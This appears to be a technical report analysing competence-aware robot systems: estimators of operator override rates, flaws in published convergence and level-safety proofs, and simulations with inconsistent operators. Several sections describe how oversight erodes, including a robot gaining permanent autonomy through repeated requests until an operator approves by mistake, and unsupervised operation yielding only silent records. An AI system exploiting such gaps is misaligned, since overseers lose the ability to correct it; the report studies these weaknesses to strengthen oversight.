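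A Gaussian process is both a classifier and a Bayesian method. It assumes that similar situations have similar override rates and computes a distribution over the smooth functions that fit the data. Uncertainty grows with distance from past attempts, so its estimates would be confident for doors like those in B and uncertain for a type of door the robot had never tried. When each response is either an override or not, the exact distribution has no simple formula, so a program has to approximate it. Computation time also grows with the cube of the number of data points, so ten times as many responses take about a thousand times as long. Rigter and colleagues give this as their reason for choosing the beta process.

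### The classifiers used in competence-aware systems

Basich and colleagues' 2020 paper leaves the choice of estimator open. They used random forests with the default settings of a standard software package for the car simulations in the 2022 paper.

For the campus robot, Basich and colleagues used a GA²M, an extension of logistic regression that replaces the fixed weights with curves and adds a term for every pair of features. They chose it because it works well when there are few features and the interactions between pairs of them matter, and because people can inspect each term. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2021), a later campus study, used the same type of model but trained it on a separate data set for each action. This kept the robot from using what it had learned about crossing roads when opening doors.

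The 2020 car simulation limited generalisation even more strictly. If the driver approved edging into the oncoming lane when another car was far away, that approval did not change the prediction for any other distance. The car could still apply what it learned to other roads of the same kind. This strict limit requires more responses, but it stops the car from applying a permission given in a safe situation to a dangerous one that looks similar.

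Both campus studies also addressed the colour-only model's problem, that the robot may lack a feature the operator uses. The robot looks for situations where it has plenty of responses but can't predict any signal with confidence. At the green doors, the colour-only model predicts silence with a probability of 0.79, which is suspiciously low for an operator assumed to be 95 percent consistent. The robot then shortlists unused features that correlate with the responses, retrains the classifier with each, and keeps the best one if it predicts held-back responses well enough.

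To make the missing features harder to find, the researchers made some irrelevant features match relevant ones. In one building, for example, each door's colour corresponded exactly to its size. In the 2021 simulation, the robot still found all four features it was missing. But a robot can only find a feature that varies in its data. When the robot in the earlier study repeated a single delivery, it used only one crosswalk and never found the missing crosswalk feature.

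The 2021 study also included a trial with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The robot first took the shortest route and needed help with a pull door. After adding door type as a feature, it avoided that door but tried to open another pull door, because it couldn't yet tell whether the operator objected to all pull doors or only the first. After a second refusal, it took a longer route that had only push doors.

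### Calibration

A CAS multiplies the predicted probability of an override by the cost of that override, so a classifier needs to give calibrated probabilities as well as rank situations correctly. For example, the operator should override about one in five of the attempts where the classifier predicts 0.2.

Some classifiers need correcting before their probabilities can be used this way. For example, a forest of 10 trees that reports the share voting for "override" can only output multiples of 0.1, so it can't distinguish a rate of 0.02 from one of 0.04. This is a problem if the threshold for unsupervised operation is 0.05. Platt scaling, a common remedy, uses held-back responses to fit a logistic curve that converts the classifier's scores into realistic probabilities.

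Checking calibration at low override rates takes a lot of data. If the classifier correctly predicts a 0.05 probability of override for each of 100 attempts, there is still a 13 percent chance that the operator will override 8 or more of them. The robot would need several hundred attempts to tell 0.05 from 0.08 with any confidence.

A calibrated model can also be useless. The colour-only model predicts 0.21, and the operator overrode 21 percent of the attempts, so it is perfectly calibrated on this data. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, does show the problem. It is 0.16 for the colour-only model and 0.05 for separate estimates by building, where lower is better. The second figure understates the error, because it tests the estimates on the same attempts that produced them. The colour-only model would also lose its calibration if the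 robot spent more of its time in C.

### Rare overrides

When overrides are rare, accuracy is misleading. Suppose the operator overrides 50 out of 1,000 attempts. A classifier that always predicts no override is right 95 percent of the time. Another classifier flags 80 attempts and catches 40 of the 50 overrides. With 40 false alarms and 10 misses, it is also right 95 percent of the time.

The Matthews correlation coefficient separates the two. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance:

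MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN count the correctly predicted overrides and silences, and FP and FN count the false alarms and misses. The second classifier scores 0.61. For the first, the formula gives 0/0, which is treated as 0 by convention.

Basich and colleagues used this coefficient to decide whether to keep a new feature. In 2021, the retrained classifier had to score above 0.5 and beat the old one by at least 0.05. In 2022, it had to score above 0 and beat the old one by 0.2. These margins are small compared with the noise in a small data set. If the robot set aside a quarter of the 53 door attempts for testing, as in the campus studies, the test set would have about 13 attempts with perhaps 3 overrides. If the classifier missed one of those overrides, a perfect score would fall to 0.78, so a single response could decide whether the robot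 kept the feature.

The same problem affects measures of the whole system. In the 2021 simulation, the robot was level-optimal in about 93 percent of all states before it had learned anything, because most states had no door or crosswalk. Similarly, in the human data that Teegavarapu and colleagues used, people intervened at about 8 percent of moments, so a program that never predicted an intervention would have been right about 92 percent of the time.

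Many training methods give rare events more weight, which distorts the predicted probabilities. If the operator overrides 5 percent of attempts and each override gets 19 times the weight of a silence, the predicted override probability for a typical attempt is 0.5 instead of 0.05. The planner would then estimate the cost of supervision at 6 units instead of 1.5. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 corrects this.

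### Many records of one event

Counting, Beta estimates and most classifiers treat each record as a separate piece of evidence. If the robot saves 10 camera frames per second and takes 6 seconds to open a door, the three silent attempts in A become 180 frames labelled "silence". With the uniform prior, the estimate for A falls from 0.20 to 0.005, and the chance of a true rate above 0.2 falls from 41 percent to almost zero, even though the operator has made no further decisions.

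A standard formula for the effective number of records is

N / (1 + (f − 1)ρ)

where N is the total number of frames, f is the number of frames per attempt and ρ is the correlation between frames from the same attempt. If ρ is 0.9, the 180 frames are worth 3.3 independent records.

Correlated frames also make a classifier look better than it is. Splitting frames at random puts nearly identical ones in both the training and test sets, so the classifier can do well by memorizing particular visits. All the frames from one visit should therefore go in the same set.

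A CAS avoids the worst of this by storing one response per action, but the actions in one trip still share many conditions. In the 2022 simulation of a car passing an obstacle, the weather and the presence of a car behind stayed the same for the whole manoeuvre. Several responses from one rainy manoeuvre are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about rain than to several.

### Correcting for the operator's mistakes

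All these methods estimate how often the operator overrides the robot. To estimate how often the robot's attempts are unacceptable, they must account for the operator's error rates, m for missed problems and a for needless overrides. The earlier correction can give impossible rates when applied directly to small samples. With m = 0.3 and a = 0.1, it gives −0.17 for A, −0.08 for B and 1.33 for C.

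The table doesn't necessarily contradict those error rates. An operator with those error rates would override between 10 and 70 percent of attempts in any building. If the true override rate in C were 70 percent, there would still be a 15 percent chance of nine or more overrides in ten attempts. The correction magnifies the chance variation in a small sample.

A classifier can avoid impossible values if its training accounts for the operator's errors. The classifier predicts q, the probability that the attempt is unacceptable. The training program uses the simple model of operator error to convert q into a predicted override rate, compares that rate with the operator's actual response, and adjusts the classifier. Researchers call this a forward correction. Since q stays between 0 and 1, the results for the three buildings would be 0, 0 and 1.

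Another method, called backward correction, changes the penalty for each wrong prediction. If L(bad) and L(good) are the ordinary penalties when the attempt was unacceptable or acceptable, the penalty after an override becomes

((1 − a) × L(bad) − m × L(good)) / (1 − m − a)

The formula for silence is the same, but with a and m swapped and "bad" and "good" swapped. The corrected penalty, averaged over the operator's mistakes, equals the penalty from perfect labels. But individual penalties can be negative, and they become very large when m + a is close to 1, so training can be unstable.

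Neither correction makes up for a lack of data. An estimate of exactly 0 for A is no more believable after forward correction. A Bayesian version with the same error rates and a uniform prior on q gives 0.29, which is higher than the Bayesian estimate of A's override rate (0.20) because this operator misses 30 percent of problems, so three silences are weaker evidence that nothing went wrong.

The robot should use its uncorrected estimate of the override rate to predict the burden of overrides, and the corrected estimate when considering whether to work unsupervised.

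### When a wrong estimate changes the decision

An error in the estimate costs something only if it makes the robot choose a different level of autonomy. With the costs from the 2022 paper, supervision costs 1 unit, an override adds 10, and handing over costs 10. If p is the override probability and nothing else differs, supervision is cheaper when

1 + 10p < 10, or p < 0.9

All the methods give estimates far below 0.9 for A and B, so the robot would choose supervision in both. This holds even for the colour-only model, whose estimate for B is four times too high.

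C is close to the limit. Counting gives exactly 0.90, a tie, while the uniform Beta estimate of 0.833 slightly favours supervision. There is a 30 percent chance that the true rate is above 0.9 and that handing over would be cheaper. But even if the operator overrode every attempt, supervision would cost only 1 unit more. Under the Beta distribution, the expected loss from choosing supervision is about 0.12 units per attempt. The estimate is most likely to lead to the wrong choice near the limit, where the two options cost nearly the same.

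Other costs would make the estimates matter much more. In general, the break-even probability is

(cost of handing over − cost of supervision) / added cost of an override

If the operator is standing at the door, the loss from handing over might be only 3 units, and the break-even probability would fall to 0.2. Counting would then favour supervision in A and B. The uniform Beta estimate would give a tie in A, with a 41 percent chance that handing over was the better choice. The colour-only model, with its estimate of 0.21, would favour handing over everywhere. In B, handing over would mean a loss of 3 units per attempt instead of 1.5, and the robot would stop receiving the responses that could correct its mistake.

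In the 2022 simulations, when the car's model lacked a feature that the simulated driver used, such as a car waiting behind, the driver's responses looked random given the classifier's features. The car learned to hand over control in a large share of its states, including some where it could have driven itself, and received no feedback after that.

Asking for permission is never the best option in the one-step comparison. It has a cost of 2 units, and a refusal adds 3. If the robot hands over after a refusal, and the operator refuses with the same probability p as they would override, the expected cost of asking is 2 + 13p, which is always more than 1 + 10p. According to the paper's appendix, the best level in these simulations was always either operator control or unsupervised operation. The simulated operators also gave clear signals. One with a consistency of 0.9 overrode about 95 percent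 of the attempts that went against its rules and about 5 percent of the others.

A robot doesn't need precise estimates to distinguish rates as different as those. In the 2020 campus simulation, a robot with randomly chosen deliveries chose the right level almost everywhere after about 375 responses in total. By Hoeffding's bound, that would be enough for accurate estimates in only two situations. The result suggests that a robot may need little data when the operator's preferences are clear-cut, but it provides little evidence of how well any of these classifiers would estimate a real operator's override rate, such as 0.2.

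The one-step comparison also leaves out the rest of the route. A wrong estimate at one door can send the robot through another building, where the doors and the errors are different.

### Which method to use

A brief search found no study that compared counting, Bayesian estimates and classifiers on the same operator's responses. The competence-aware papers used GA²Ms and random forests in different simulations, so their results don't show which of the two predicts better.

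The closest related study, *Managing the unexpected* (2025), predicts whether control-room operators in an industrial plant will respond correctly to alarms. It uses logistic regression to select the most informative measurements of the operators' behaviour, then makes the predictions with a Bayesian network (a model of how several variables depend on each other), partly because Bayesian networks handle missing data well. It doesn't test the two methods against each other.

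A robot could similarly combine methods by using a classifier's prediction as the prior for each building and letting responses from that building gradually outweigh it. If the classifier based on door weight predicted 0.047 for A, and the designer treated that as worth 10 imaginary attempts, the estimate would be 0.036 after three silences or 0.27 after three overrides.

| Method | Data needed | Uncertainty | New situations | Typical failure |
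|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Many attempts in every situation | Needs a separate calculation | No estimate | Estimates of 0 or 1 after a few attempts |
| Beta or Dirichlet | Few attempts, if the prior is good | Built in | Only the prior | The prior dominates in rare situations |
| Correlated beta process or Gaussian process | Fewer per situation, because similar ones share data; Gaussian processes are slow with large data sets | Built in, and larger far from past attempts | Uses similarity | Treats situations as alike when the operator doesn't |
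| Logistic regression or GA²M | Moderate, if there are few features | Needs a separate calculation | Uses shared features | Lacks a feature or combination that the operator uses |
| Random forest | More, especially when overrides are rare | Rough, from disagreement between trees | Uses shared features, but can't extend trends beyond its data | Poorly calibrated probabilities |

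## What the convergence proofs establish

A competence-aware system should settle on the right level of autonomy everywhere if it receives unlimited responses from an operator with fixed habits. Basich and colleagues published a proof of this in 2020 and a revised one in 2022. Both proofs concern the limit as the number of responses grows, so neither establishes how many responses are enough.

### From estimates to levels

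The theory first has to exclude robots that can never finish a task. If a robot can only ask for permission and its operator always refuses, the robot stays where it is forever. Including the "none" level prevents this, because the operator can then complete any action, though perhaps at a high cost.

Let λ̂ₜ be the robot's estimate of the feedback profile in some situation after t responses. If each response is an independent draw from the operator's true profile λᴴ, and λᴴ never changes, then for any margin d above 0

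P(|λ̂ₜ − λᴴ| > d) → 0 as t → ∞

The convergence result follows from the law of large numbers, which is also why the share of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses approaches one half. The law applies directly to estimates made by counting, and also to Bayesian estimates if the prior doesn't exclude the true profile. It doesn't automatically apply to the random forests in the 2022 simulations, because a classifier pools data from different situations and may lack a feature needed to tell them apart.

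The proofs get from estimates to decisions using the expected value of sample information, which is the average improvement in the robot's choice of level if it sees one more response before choosing. If every situation keeps coming up, this value falls towards zero everywhere, a condition the papers call λ-stationarity.

The robot explores with the gated rule until the value of another response is below a small threshold everywhere, then uses the lowest-cost level in its autonomy profile. Basich and colleagues conclude that the robot will become level-optimal in every situation if the right level is reachable. The gated rule moves one step at a time, so the operator must be willing to allow every level on the way. If an operator would let the robot open doors unsupervised but refuses to stand and watch it, a robot that starts with "none" and "verified" can't reach the unsupervised level.

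Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, extend the convergence results to several operators under the same conditions.

### Why one more response stops mattering

A robot that is certain of the feedback profile keeps the same profile whatever the operator does next. The expected cost c(l) of each level therefore stays the same, and so does the cheapest level. If P(σ) is the probability of signal σ, the value of one more signal is

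min c(l) − Σ P(σ) × min c(l) = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1. The value also approaches zero as the robot becomes more certain, as long as small changes in the profile make only small changes in the costs.

The 2022 proof reaches the same answer, but its intermediate steps don't follow. It maximises a value U instead of minimising a cost. For a robot that is certain of the profile, the printed steps are, in slightly simplified notation:

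Σ max U(l)λᴴ(σ|l) − max U(l)

= Σ max U(l)(1 − λᴴ(σ|l))

= max U(l)(1 − Σ λᴴ(σ|l)) = 0

The sums run over signals and the maxima over levels. Suppose there is only one level, with a value of −2, and the operator overrides 10 percent of attempts. The first line then equals 0, the second equals −2 and the third equals 0, so two errors cancel.

With several levels, the first line is wrong too, because it uses the same l for the level that produces the signal and the level the robot chooses afterwards. Suppose verified autonomy has a value of −3 and supervised autonomy −2. Approval can't occur under supervision, so its term there is 0, which is higher than any negative number. The same happens with every other signal, so the sum is 0 and the whole expression equals 2, although no signal could change the robot's choice. The definition should keep fixed the level that produces the signal. With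 that correction, the direct argument applies and the result holds.

### Stopping too early

The next response is worthless to a robot that is already certain, but it can also be worthless to one that is still unsure. When the operator is standing at the door, as before, handing over costs only 3 units. Supervision costs 1 unit, plus 10 if the operator overrides. With a uniform prior, the robot starts with an override estimate of 0.5, which puts the expected cost of supervision at 6 units, so it hands over. One attempt without an override would lower the estimate to 1/3 and the expected cost to 4.3 units, so the robot would still hand over.

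Before the robot has learned anything, the next response is therefore worth exactly zero, even though four silent attempts in a row would change its choice. This prior gives a 20 percent chance that supervision is the better choice. A robot that stopped exploring whenever one more response was worth nothing would never learn whether it is.

The level-optimality proof has a gap because it treats the estimate as equal to the true profile once exploration stops. Exploration stops after a finite time, and the estimate matches the true profile only in the limit. The proof also ends by showing only that the robot has a nonzero probability of reaching the right level, which doesn't guarantee that it will. If the operator grants each request for that level with probability 0.05, the robot still has a 36 percent chance of having no permission after 20 requests.

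Both gaps would close if the robot explored forever at a rate that falls slowly enough. It would keep making occasional attempts at levels it believes are worse, so it would be level-optimal on all but a shrinking share of attempts.

### Two definitions of consistency

In the 2020 paper, consistency means repeatability, or how reliably the operator gives the same response to the same query. The 2022 paper repeats that description in words, but its formal definition is the ε-consistency introduced earlier, which measures accuracy. If f(s, a) is the correct response, the definition requires

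λᴴ(f(s, a) | s, a) ≥ ε for every state s and action a

An operator's consistency and accuracy can differ a lot. Suppose an operator wants the robot to open light doors, but one light door looks heavy, so they override the robot there every time. Their responses at that door are perfectly consistent and always wrong by their own standard. More generally, if there are two possible signals and the operator gives the correct one with probability ε, two responses to the same query match with probability ε² + (1 − ε)². This is 0.82 whether the operator is right or wrong 90 percent of the time.

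The convergence proof requires the operator's response probabilities to stay fixed over time, but it requires neither kind of consistency. It holds even for an operator who responds by tossing a coin, as long as the coin's bias doesn't change. Mahmud and colleagues nonetheless list perfect consistency among the original model's assumptions, and describe its operator as "a stationary black box oracle".

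Accuracy still matters for what the robot converges to, since it can be level-optimal for an operator whose overrides are mostly mistakes.

### Responses that aren't independent or fixed

Real operators' responses may depend on each other. An override can make an operator wary for the next few attempts, and a tired operator may miss several problems in a row. The estimate can still converge if these effects fade, but it will need more data.

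Basich and colleagues accept that an operator who is new to the robot may respond differently at first. They argue that the operator's habits will eventually settle if the robot's abilities stay the same, and that later responses will then outweigh the early mistakes. But the robot will not receive those later responses if early overrides have already led it to hand over control.

The robot's own choices can also change the distribution. Suppose it can't tell buildings apart, and the operator overrides 5 percent of its attempts at green doors in building B and 90 percent in building C. If the robot divides its attempts equally, its override rate at green doors is 47.5 percent. If it then makes nine out of ten attempts in B, the rate falls to 13.5 percent, although the operator hasn't changed. The 2022 paper notes that a robot with missing features still converges to its competence for the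 features it uses, which may be low. This convergence also requires the mix of situations behind each set of features to stay fixed.

The same paper also gives a result for robots that can add features. If all the features the operator uses are available to the robot, and every situation keeps coming up, the robot will eventually be able to predict the operator's response with confidence in every situation. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, Basich's 2023 dissertation, relaxes other assumptions, including that there is only one operator and that feedback always concerns the robot's current action.

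### Situations the robot stops visiting

The proofs require the robot to revisit every situation infinitely often, but a good planner avoids situations with a high expected cost. Suppose a robot can reach an office through a supervised door, with 3 units of travel, or by a detour that costs 10. With a uniform prior, the door route has an expected cost of 9, so the robot tries it. If the operator overrides the attempt, the expected cost rises to 10.7, and the robot takes the detour from then on. If the true override rate is 0.05, the door route's expected cost is actually 4.5, so the robot wastes an average of 5.5 units per trip and never gets the responses that would correct its estimate.

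Many situations can go unvisited without harm. In one of the 2022 driving simulations, the car never visited parts of the state space, so it never became level-optimal across all of it, but its costs still fell. A wrong estimate for a street is harmless if the car has another good reason to avoid that street, but harmful if the estimate is the only reason.

A designer could satisfy the visiting condition by sending the robot through the door on 1 percent of its trips. But the robot would then need about 18,500 trips, or five years at ten trips a day, to make the 185 attempts calculated earlier from Hoeffding's bound.

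Visiting the door also isn't enough if the robot always uses the same level there, because it needs responses at every level it compares.

### Levels that stop producing evidence

Two levels can stop the learning even at doors the robot visits every day. One is "none", where the cars that handed over control too often in the 2022 simulations got stuck.

The other is unsupervised operation. With nobody watching, the robot records silence every time, or nothing in the 2020 version. If it records silence, its estimated probability of silence converges, correctly, to 1. The robot would get the same record whether it opened every door perfectly or scratched every one.

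The robot also has no reason to return to supervision, which takes more human effort. It can be λ-stationary and level-optimal under the formal definitions without anyone knowing whether its work is acceptable.

### What level-safety allows

The proof of level-safety is short. Let κᴴ(s, a) be the set of levels that the operator would allow in a situation, and κₜ(s, a) the robot's autonomy profile at time t. If the profile starts inside κᴴ, and the robot adds a level only after the operator says yes, then

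κₜ(s, a) ⊆ κᴴ(s, a) for every situation and every t

The 2022 paper defines κᴴ to include every level that the operator would allow "with nonzero probability". A level therefore counts as allowed even if the operator would approve it only once in a thousand requests, by pressing the wrong button. If every request has some chance of being approved by mistake, κᴴ contains all levels and level-safety excludes none of them.

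Repeated requests make this a practical problem. Suppose the operator should refuse a level but mistakenly approves 10 percent of requests for it. After ten independent requests, the probability of at least one mistaken permission is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The gated rule never removes a level, so a single mistaken approval gives the robot permanent permission for that level. If mistakes are independent and requests are unlimited, the robot will eventually get permission for every level it keeps asking for. The level-optimality proof relies on this same process to give the robot access to the right level. Repeated requests add less risk when the mistakes come from a lasting misunderstanding, because the responses are then not independent.

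The best reply is that the robot doesn't have to use a level just because it is permitted. Suppose the operator mistakenly allows supervised operation at a heavy door and then overrides every attempt. Each attempt costs 11 units, while handing over costs 10. With a uniform prior, the planner would return to handing over after nine overrides, without any change to the autonomy profile. The mistaken permission would therefore add about 9 units of cost in total.

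This reply fails if the mistaken permission is for unsupervised operation, because the robot then has no overrides to predict. It also fails under supervision if the operator misses problems that should lead to an override. It fails too if a single attempt could do serious damage, as when a car pulls into oncoming traffic, because the robot may not get nine chances to learn.

Requiring two separate approvals would reduce the risk. If mistakes were independent, the chance of a mistaken permission would fall from 10 percent per request to 1 percent per pair of requests, and the chance of at least one over ten pairs would be 9.6 percent. An operator who approves the right level 90 percent of the time would grant it in 81 percent of pairs, so the robot would take somewhat longer to reach it.

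A system could also withdraw permissions. *ARC* (2026), a proposed governance scheme for deployed robots, suspends a permission that no longer meets its conditions and automatically lowers the robot's autonomy by one level. In a CAS, one condition could be a regular period of supervised operation. This would limit how long a mistaken permission lasts and give the robot new responses from a human who is watching it.

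*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a warning system that learns from examples of a person stopping the robot when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The system is guaranteed to flag a chosen fraction of the robot's future errors, but the guarantee does not cover permissions.

Conformal prediction can work with very little data. Suppose a program gives each of nine recorded errors a danger score, and the robot raises a warning whenever a new score is at least as high as the lowest of the nine. If a tenth error comes from the same source, it has at most a one-in-ten chance of scoring below all nine, so the robot will catch it at least 90 percent of the time. The robot doesn't have to keep revisiting every situation forever for this guarantee to hold, but future errors must resemble the recorded ones. If the person consistently misses one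 kind of error, the nine examples won't include it, and the guarantee won't cover it.

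## Simulated operators who answer inconsistently

The convergence proofs don't establish how many responses are enough, so Basich and colleagues measured learning speed in simulations. The simulated operator is a program that follows fixed rules but sometimes picks a response at random instead.

### How many responses the robots needed

In 2020, Basich and colleagues tested a campus delivery robot on two tasks. When the robot repeated the same delivery, it was level-optimal in nearly all reachable states after about 275 signals. When each episode had a random start and destination, it was level-optimal in nearly all states on the campus after about 375 signals.

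A state is reachable if the robot's current plan could lead to it, so the set of reachable states shrinks as the robot settles on a route. After 150 episodes, the robot with the fixed delivery used the right level in only about 90 percent of all states, because it had stopped visiting most of the others. With the same number of episodes and a similar number of signals, the robot with random deliveries used the right level in about 95 percent. It needed 450 episodes to get close to 100 percent, but it would then have been much better prepared for a new delivery.

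The robot with the fixed delivery passed through the intermediate levels. By episode 25, it was doing half of its actions under supervision and asking for approval for only 12.5 percent. By episode 100, it no longer used either level.

In another simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle in its lane. It was level-optimal in almost 90 percent of states after fewer than 60 feedback signals, most of them from the first 20 episodes. That share then stayed about the same because the car had found a way to pass the obstacle entirely unsupervised and received no more feedback.

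The campus results are averages over ten runs and varied little between runs, so they probably weren't due to luck. But all the runs used the same kind of simulated operator, so the small variation doesn't show that the robot would learn equally fast from different people. The scores also include states without an obstacle, where the robot had little to learn. The 2020 paper gives no error rate for its operator, so it's hard to tell how much inconsistency affected these numbers.

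### Four drivers with different error rates

In 2022, Basich and colleagues directly varied the error rate using a simulated car that drove between randomly chosen places on a map based on Amherst, Massachusetts. The car's driver objected to certain manoeuvres, such as overtaking on a single-lane road, or turning right when the view was blocked and both a pedestrian and another vehicle were at the intersection.

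Three of the simulated drivers had a fixed consistency of 0.8, 0.9 or 1.0. The fourth started at 0.6 and gained 0.1 after each route, to represent someone who gradually learns what the car can do.

The drivers' accuracy was higher than their consistency. A driver with a consistency of 0.8 follows the rules 80 percent of the time and picks a response at random the other 20 percent. Only two signals are possible at each level where the driver must respond, so half of the random picks are correct, and the driver is right 90 percent of the time.

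| Consistency in the simulation | Acceptable attempts overridden | Unacceptable attempts overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 80% |

The car became level-optimal in all reachable states with all four drivers. It needed roughly twice as many signals with the 0.8 driver as with the 0.9 or 1.0 driver.

The 0.15 limit on override likelihood for unsupervised driving may explain much of this difference. The 0.9 driver overrides 5 percent of acceptable attempts, well below the limit. The 0.8 driver overrides 10 percent, so a few extra overrides by chance can keep the car's estimate above the limit. If the car simply counted overrides, its estimate after 20 acceptable attempts would have a 92 percent chance of being below the limit for the 0.9 driver and a 68 percent chance for the 0.8 driver. These percentages are only a rough guide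 because the car used random forests, which combine data from different situations.

A driver who stayed at 0.6 would have been a much harder test. This driver would override 20 percent of acceptable attempts, so the car could get permission only if the driver happened to override unusually few. After 20 attempts, the chance of this is about 21 percent.

The driver who started at 0.6 improved quickly, with an error rate of 20 percent on the first route, then 15, 10 and 5 percent, and zero from the fifth route on. The car learned about as quickly from this driver as from the 0.9 and 1.0 drivers. Basich and colleagues conclude that a CAS can learn efficiently from an operator who understands it poorly at first but improves steadily. This is a mild test of a changing operator, though, because the driver made no errors on 96 of the first 100 routes. The improvement also followed a fixed schedule,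 regardless of what the car did.

The CAS was also compared with a car that always drove under supervision. On one fixed route with the 0.9 driver, the CAS had clearly lower costs after fewer than 40 signals. Across random routes, the always-supervised car needed feedback at a constant rate. The CAS saved some effort by changing its route to avoid areas with many pedestrians, blocked views and single-lane roads, such as downtown Amherst.

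The car learned more slowly in the 2022 version of the obstacle-passing task, needing slightly more than 100 signals to become level-optimal in all reachable states. Basich and colleagues attribute this to a stricter limit of 0.05 on override likelihood. A driver with a consistency of 0.9 would have an override likelihood exactly at that limit in acceptable situations, so even a fairly reliable driver could delay permission for a long time.

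### Why random mistakes mostly cost time

Suppose two operators each supervise a robot at ten doors, all of which it can open safely. The first randomly overrides 10 percent of attempts at each door. The second misjudges one door and overrides every attempt there, but overrides none at the other nine. If the robot visits all the doors equally often, both operators are right 90 percent of the time.

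After 20 visits to each door, the first operator will have overridden the robot about twice at each one. The chance of at least ten overrides at any given door is less than 1 in 100,000. With more visits, the estimated override rate gets closer to 10 percent, and the robot can still infer that the operator usually accepts its actions.

More visits don't help with the second operator. After 20 overrides in 20 attempts, the robot would be confident that it shouldn't open that door, and after 200 it would be more confident. If it then let the operator open the door, it would still count as level-optimal.

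Operators can also make systematic mistakes by erring mostly in one direction. Suppose half of a car's attempts are acceptable. A nervous driver who overrides 20 percent of the acceptable attempts and all of the unacceptable ones is wrong 10 percent of the time, as is the 0.8 driver. But the nervous driver's override rate in acceptable situations exceeds the 0.15 limit, so the car would usually stay under supervision. A driver who misses 20 percent of the unacceptable attempts and never overrides an acceptable one is also wrong 10 percent of the time, but the car would get permission quickly in acceptable situations.

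Even random mistakes can change the best level if there are enough of them. With the 2022 costs, handing over would cost 10 units. Supervising a manoeuvre that the driver considers unacceptable would cost 11 with the 1.0 driver, 10.5 with the 0.9 driver and 10 with the 0.8 driver, but only 9 with a driver who stayed at 0.6. The car would choose supervision for that last driver because the driver fails to object one time in five, although the driver's rules haven't changed.

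In the navigation simulation, an operator's failure to object at an intersection had no further consequences, because every manoeuvre there succeeded. The results therefore measure how much operator effort the car saved, but not whether it would be safe with an operator who misses real problems.

The simulated mistakes are also independent of each other, unlike those of a tired operator. Suppose a robot makes 20 attempts during a shift, and the operator's responses to them have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula used earlier for camera frames, those responses would be worth about two independent ones. The signal counts from the simulations could be far too low for such an operator.

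The simulated operator's error rate is also the same on an empty road as at a crowded intersection with a blocked view. If a real operator made more mistakes at the intersection, the robot could learn those mistakes as if they were a rule. These simulations can't show how well a CAS would handle either pattern.

### Consistent operators who look random

An operator can seem inconsistent without making any mistakes, as in the earlier example of light and heavy doors. In a similar example from Basich and colleagues, a robot can open push doors but not pull doors, and its model doesn't distinguish between them. If the robot meets equal numbers of both, it can't tell an operator who always judges correctly from one who tosses a coin.

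Suppose this robot works under supervision instead, with the same 2022 costs, and the operator overrides it at every pull door. Its predicted override rate is 0.5 everywhere, so supervision costs 6 units per door. That rate is far above the 0.15 limit, so the robot wouldn't get permission to open push doors alone. If it could tell the door types apart, it could open push doors unsupervised at no operator cost and hand over pull doors for 10 units, an average of 5 per door.

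A missing feature can hurt learning much more than random mistakes. In an early campus study, Basich and colleagues used an operator who responded randomly only 5 percent of the time, but the robot initially lacked three features that the operator used: door size, how doors opened, and visibility at crosswalks. On a fixed delivery, a robot that couldn't add features was level-optimal in less than 40 percent of the states it had visited. A robot that could add them scored more than 40 percentage points higher, with over 100 fewer signals. The car with the 0.8 driver needed more signals but still reached level-optimality in 100 percent of reachable states, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

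In 2022, Basich and colleagues also simulated drivers with different reasons for taking over:

- The "Cautious" driver took over in bad weather. In the obstacle-passing task, this meant snow, or rain at night.
- The "Conscientious" driver worried about holding up other people, and took over when the car waited too long with another vehicle behind it.
- The "Rushed" driver, who appeared only in the obstacle-passing task, took over when the car waited too long or didn't go when it had priority.

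The car's sensors could detect these conditions, but its planning model did not initially include them. The weather didn't affect how well the simulated car drove, so the Cautious driver's overrides reflected distrust rather than a technical problem.

Without these features, the car in the obstacle-passing task came to rely on handing over, as described earlier, even though the one-step comparison favours this only at override rates above 0.9. Handing over costs 10 units for the whole manoeuvre, while the costs of supervision can add up over several steps. Suppose passing the obstacle takes four steps, the weather is bad on 30 percent of trips, and a driver overrides every step in bad weather but gives the car back each time. Supervision would cost an average of 4 units per step, or 16 in total, so a car that couldn't take the weather into account would do better to hand over every time,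 at a cost of 10. If it could take the weather into account, it would hand over only in bad weather and drive unsupervised otherwise, at an average cost of 3.

When the car could add features, it needed fewer than 50 signals with each of the three drivers to become level-optimal in all or nearly all of the states it visited. In the navigation task, it added only features that the driver used. However, the researchers had made all the relevant features available. A real driver could react to something the car doesn't measure, such as a strange noise, and the car would then have no matching feature to add.

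### Telling the two causes apart

A CAS can check whether an operator's responses fit a single rule with a few random mistakes. Basich and colleagues calculate how likely the recorded responses would be if one signal were correct and the operator gave it with at least the assumed consistency. Suppose an operator approves 12 of 20 requests at closed doors and refuses the other 8. If approval were always correct and the operator made mistakes 5 percent of the time, the chance of 8 or more refusals would be about 3 in a million. Two refusals in 20 would be unremarkable, since the chance of at least two is 26 percent.

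The early campus study used a simpler safeguard, requiring at least 30 visits before the robot could conclude that a feature was missing. Both methods make the robot less likely to search for a feature because of a few chance responses.

However, the check can show only that the responses don't fit one rule under the robot's current features. An operator who approves doors at random would also fail it. The method assumes that operators are mostly consistent, so it treats a failure as a sign of a missing feature. If no feature improves the predictions, either the operator is inconsistent or the relevant feature isn't available.

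Repeating identical requests would distinguish these explanations better. Suppose the operator approves half of all requests at closed doors, and the robot asks twice at each of ten doors. If the operator responds at random, the two answers will match at about five doors, and the chance of a match at all ten is 1 in 1,024. If the operator follows a rule based on door type and makes mistakes 5 percent of the time, the answers will match at about nine. The robot can make this comparison without knowing about door types, as long as it can recognise individual doors.

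When the robot returns to the same door, the operator may answer differently because something else has changed, such as the weather or the number of people nearby. To avoid this, the robot could show the operator the same recording twice and ask each time whether it should continue, with enough time between showings that the operator doesn't remember the first answer. Different answers would be evidence of real inconsistency, although the operator might also have become tired or changed their mind about the robot.

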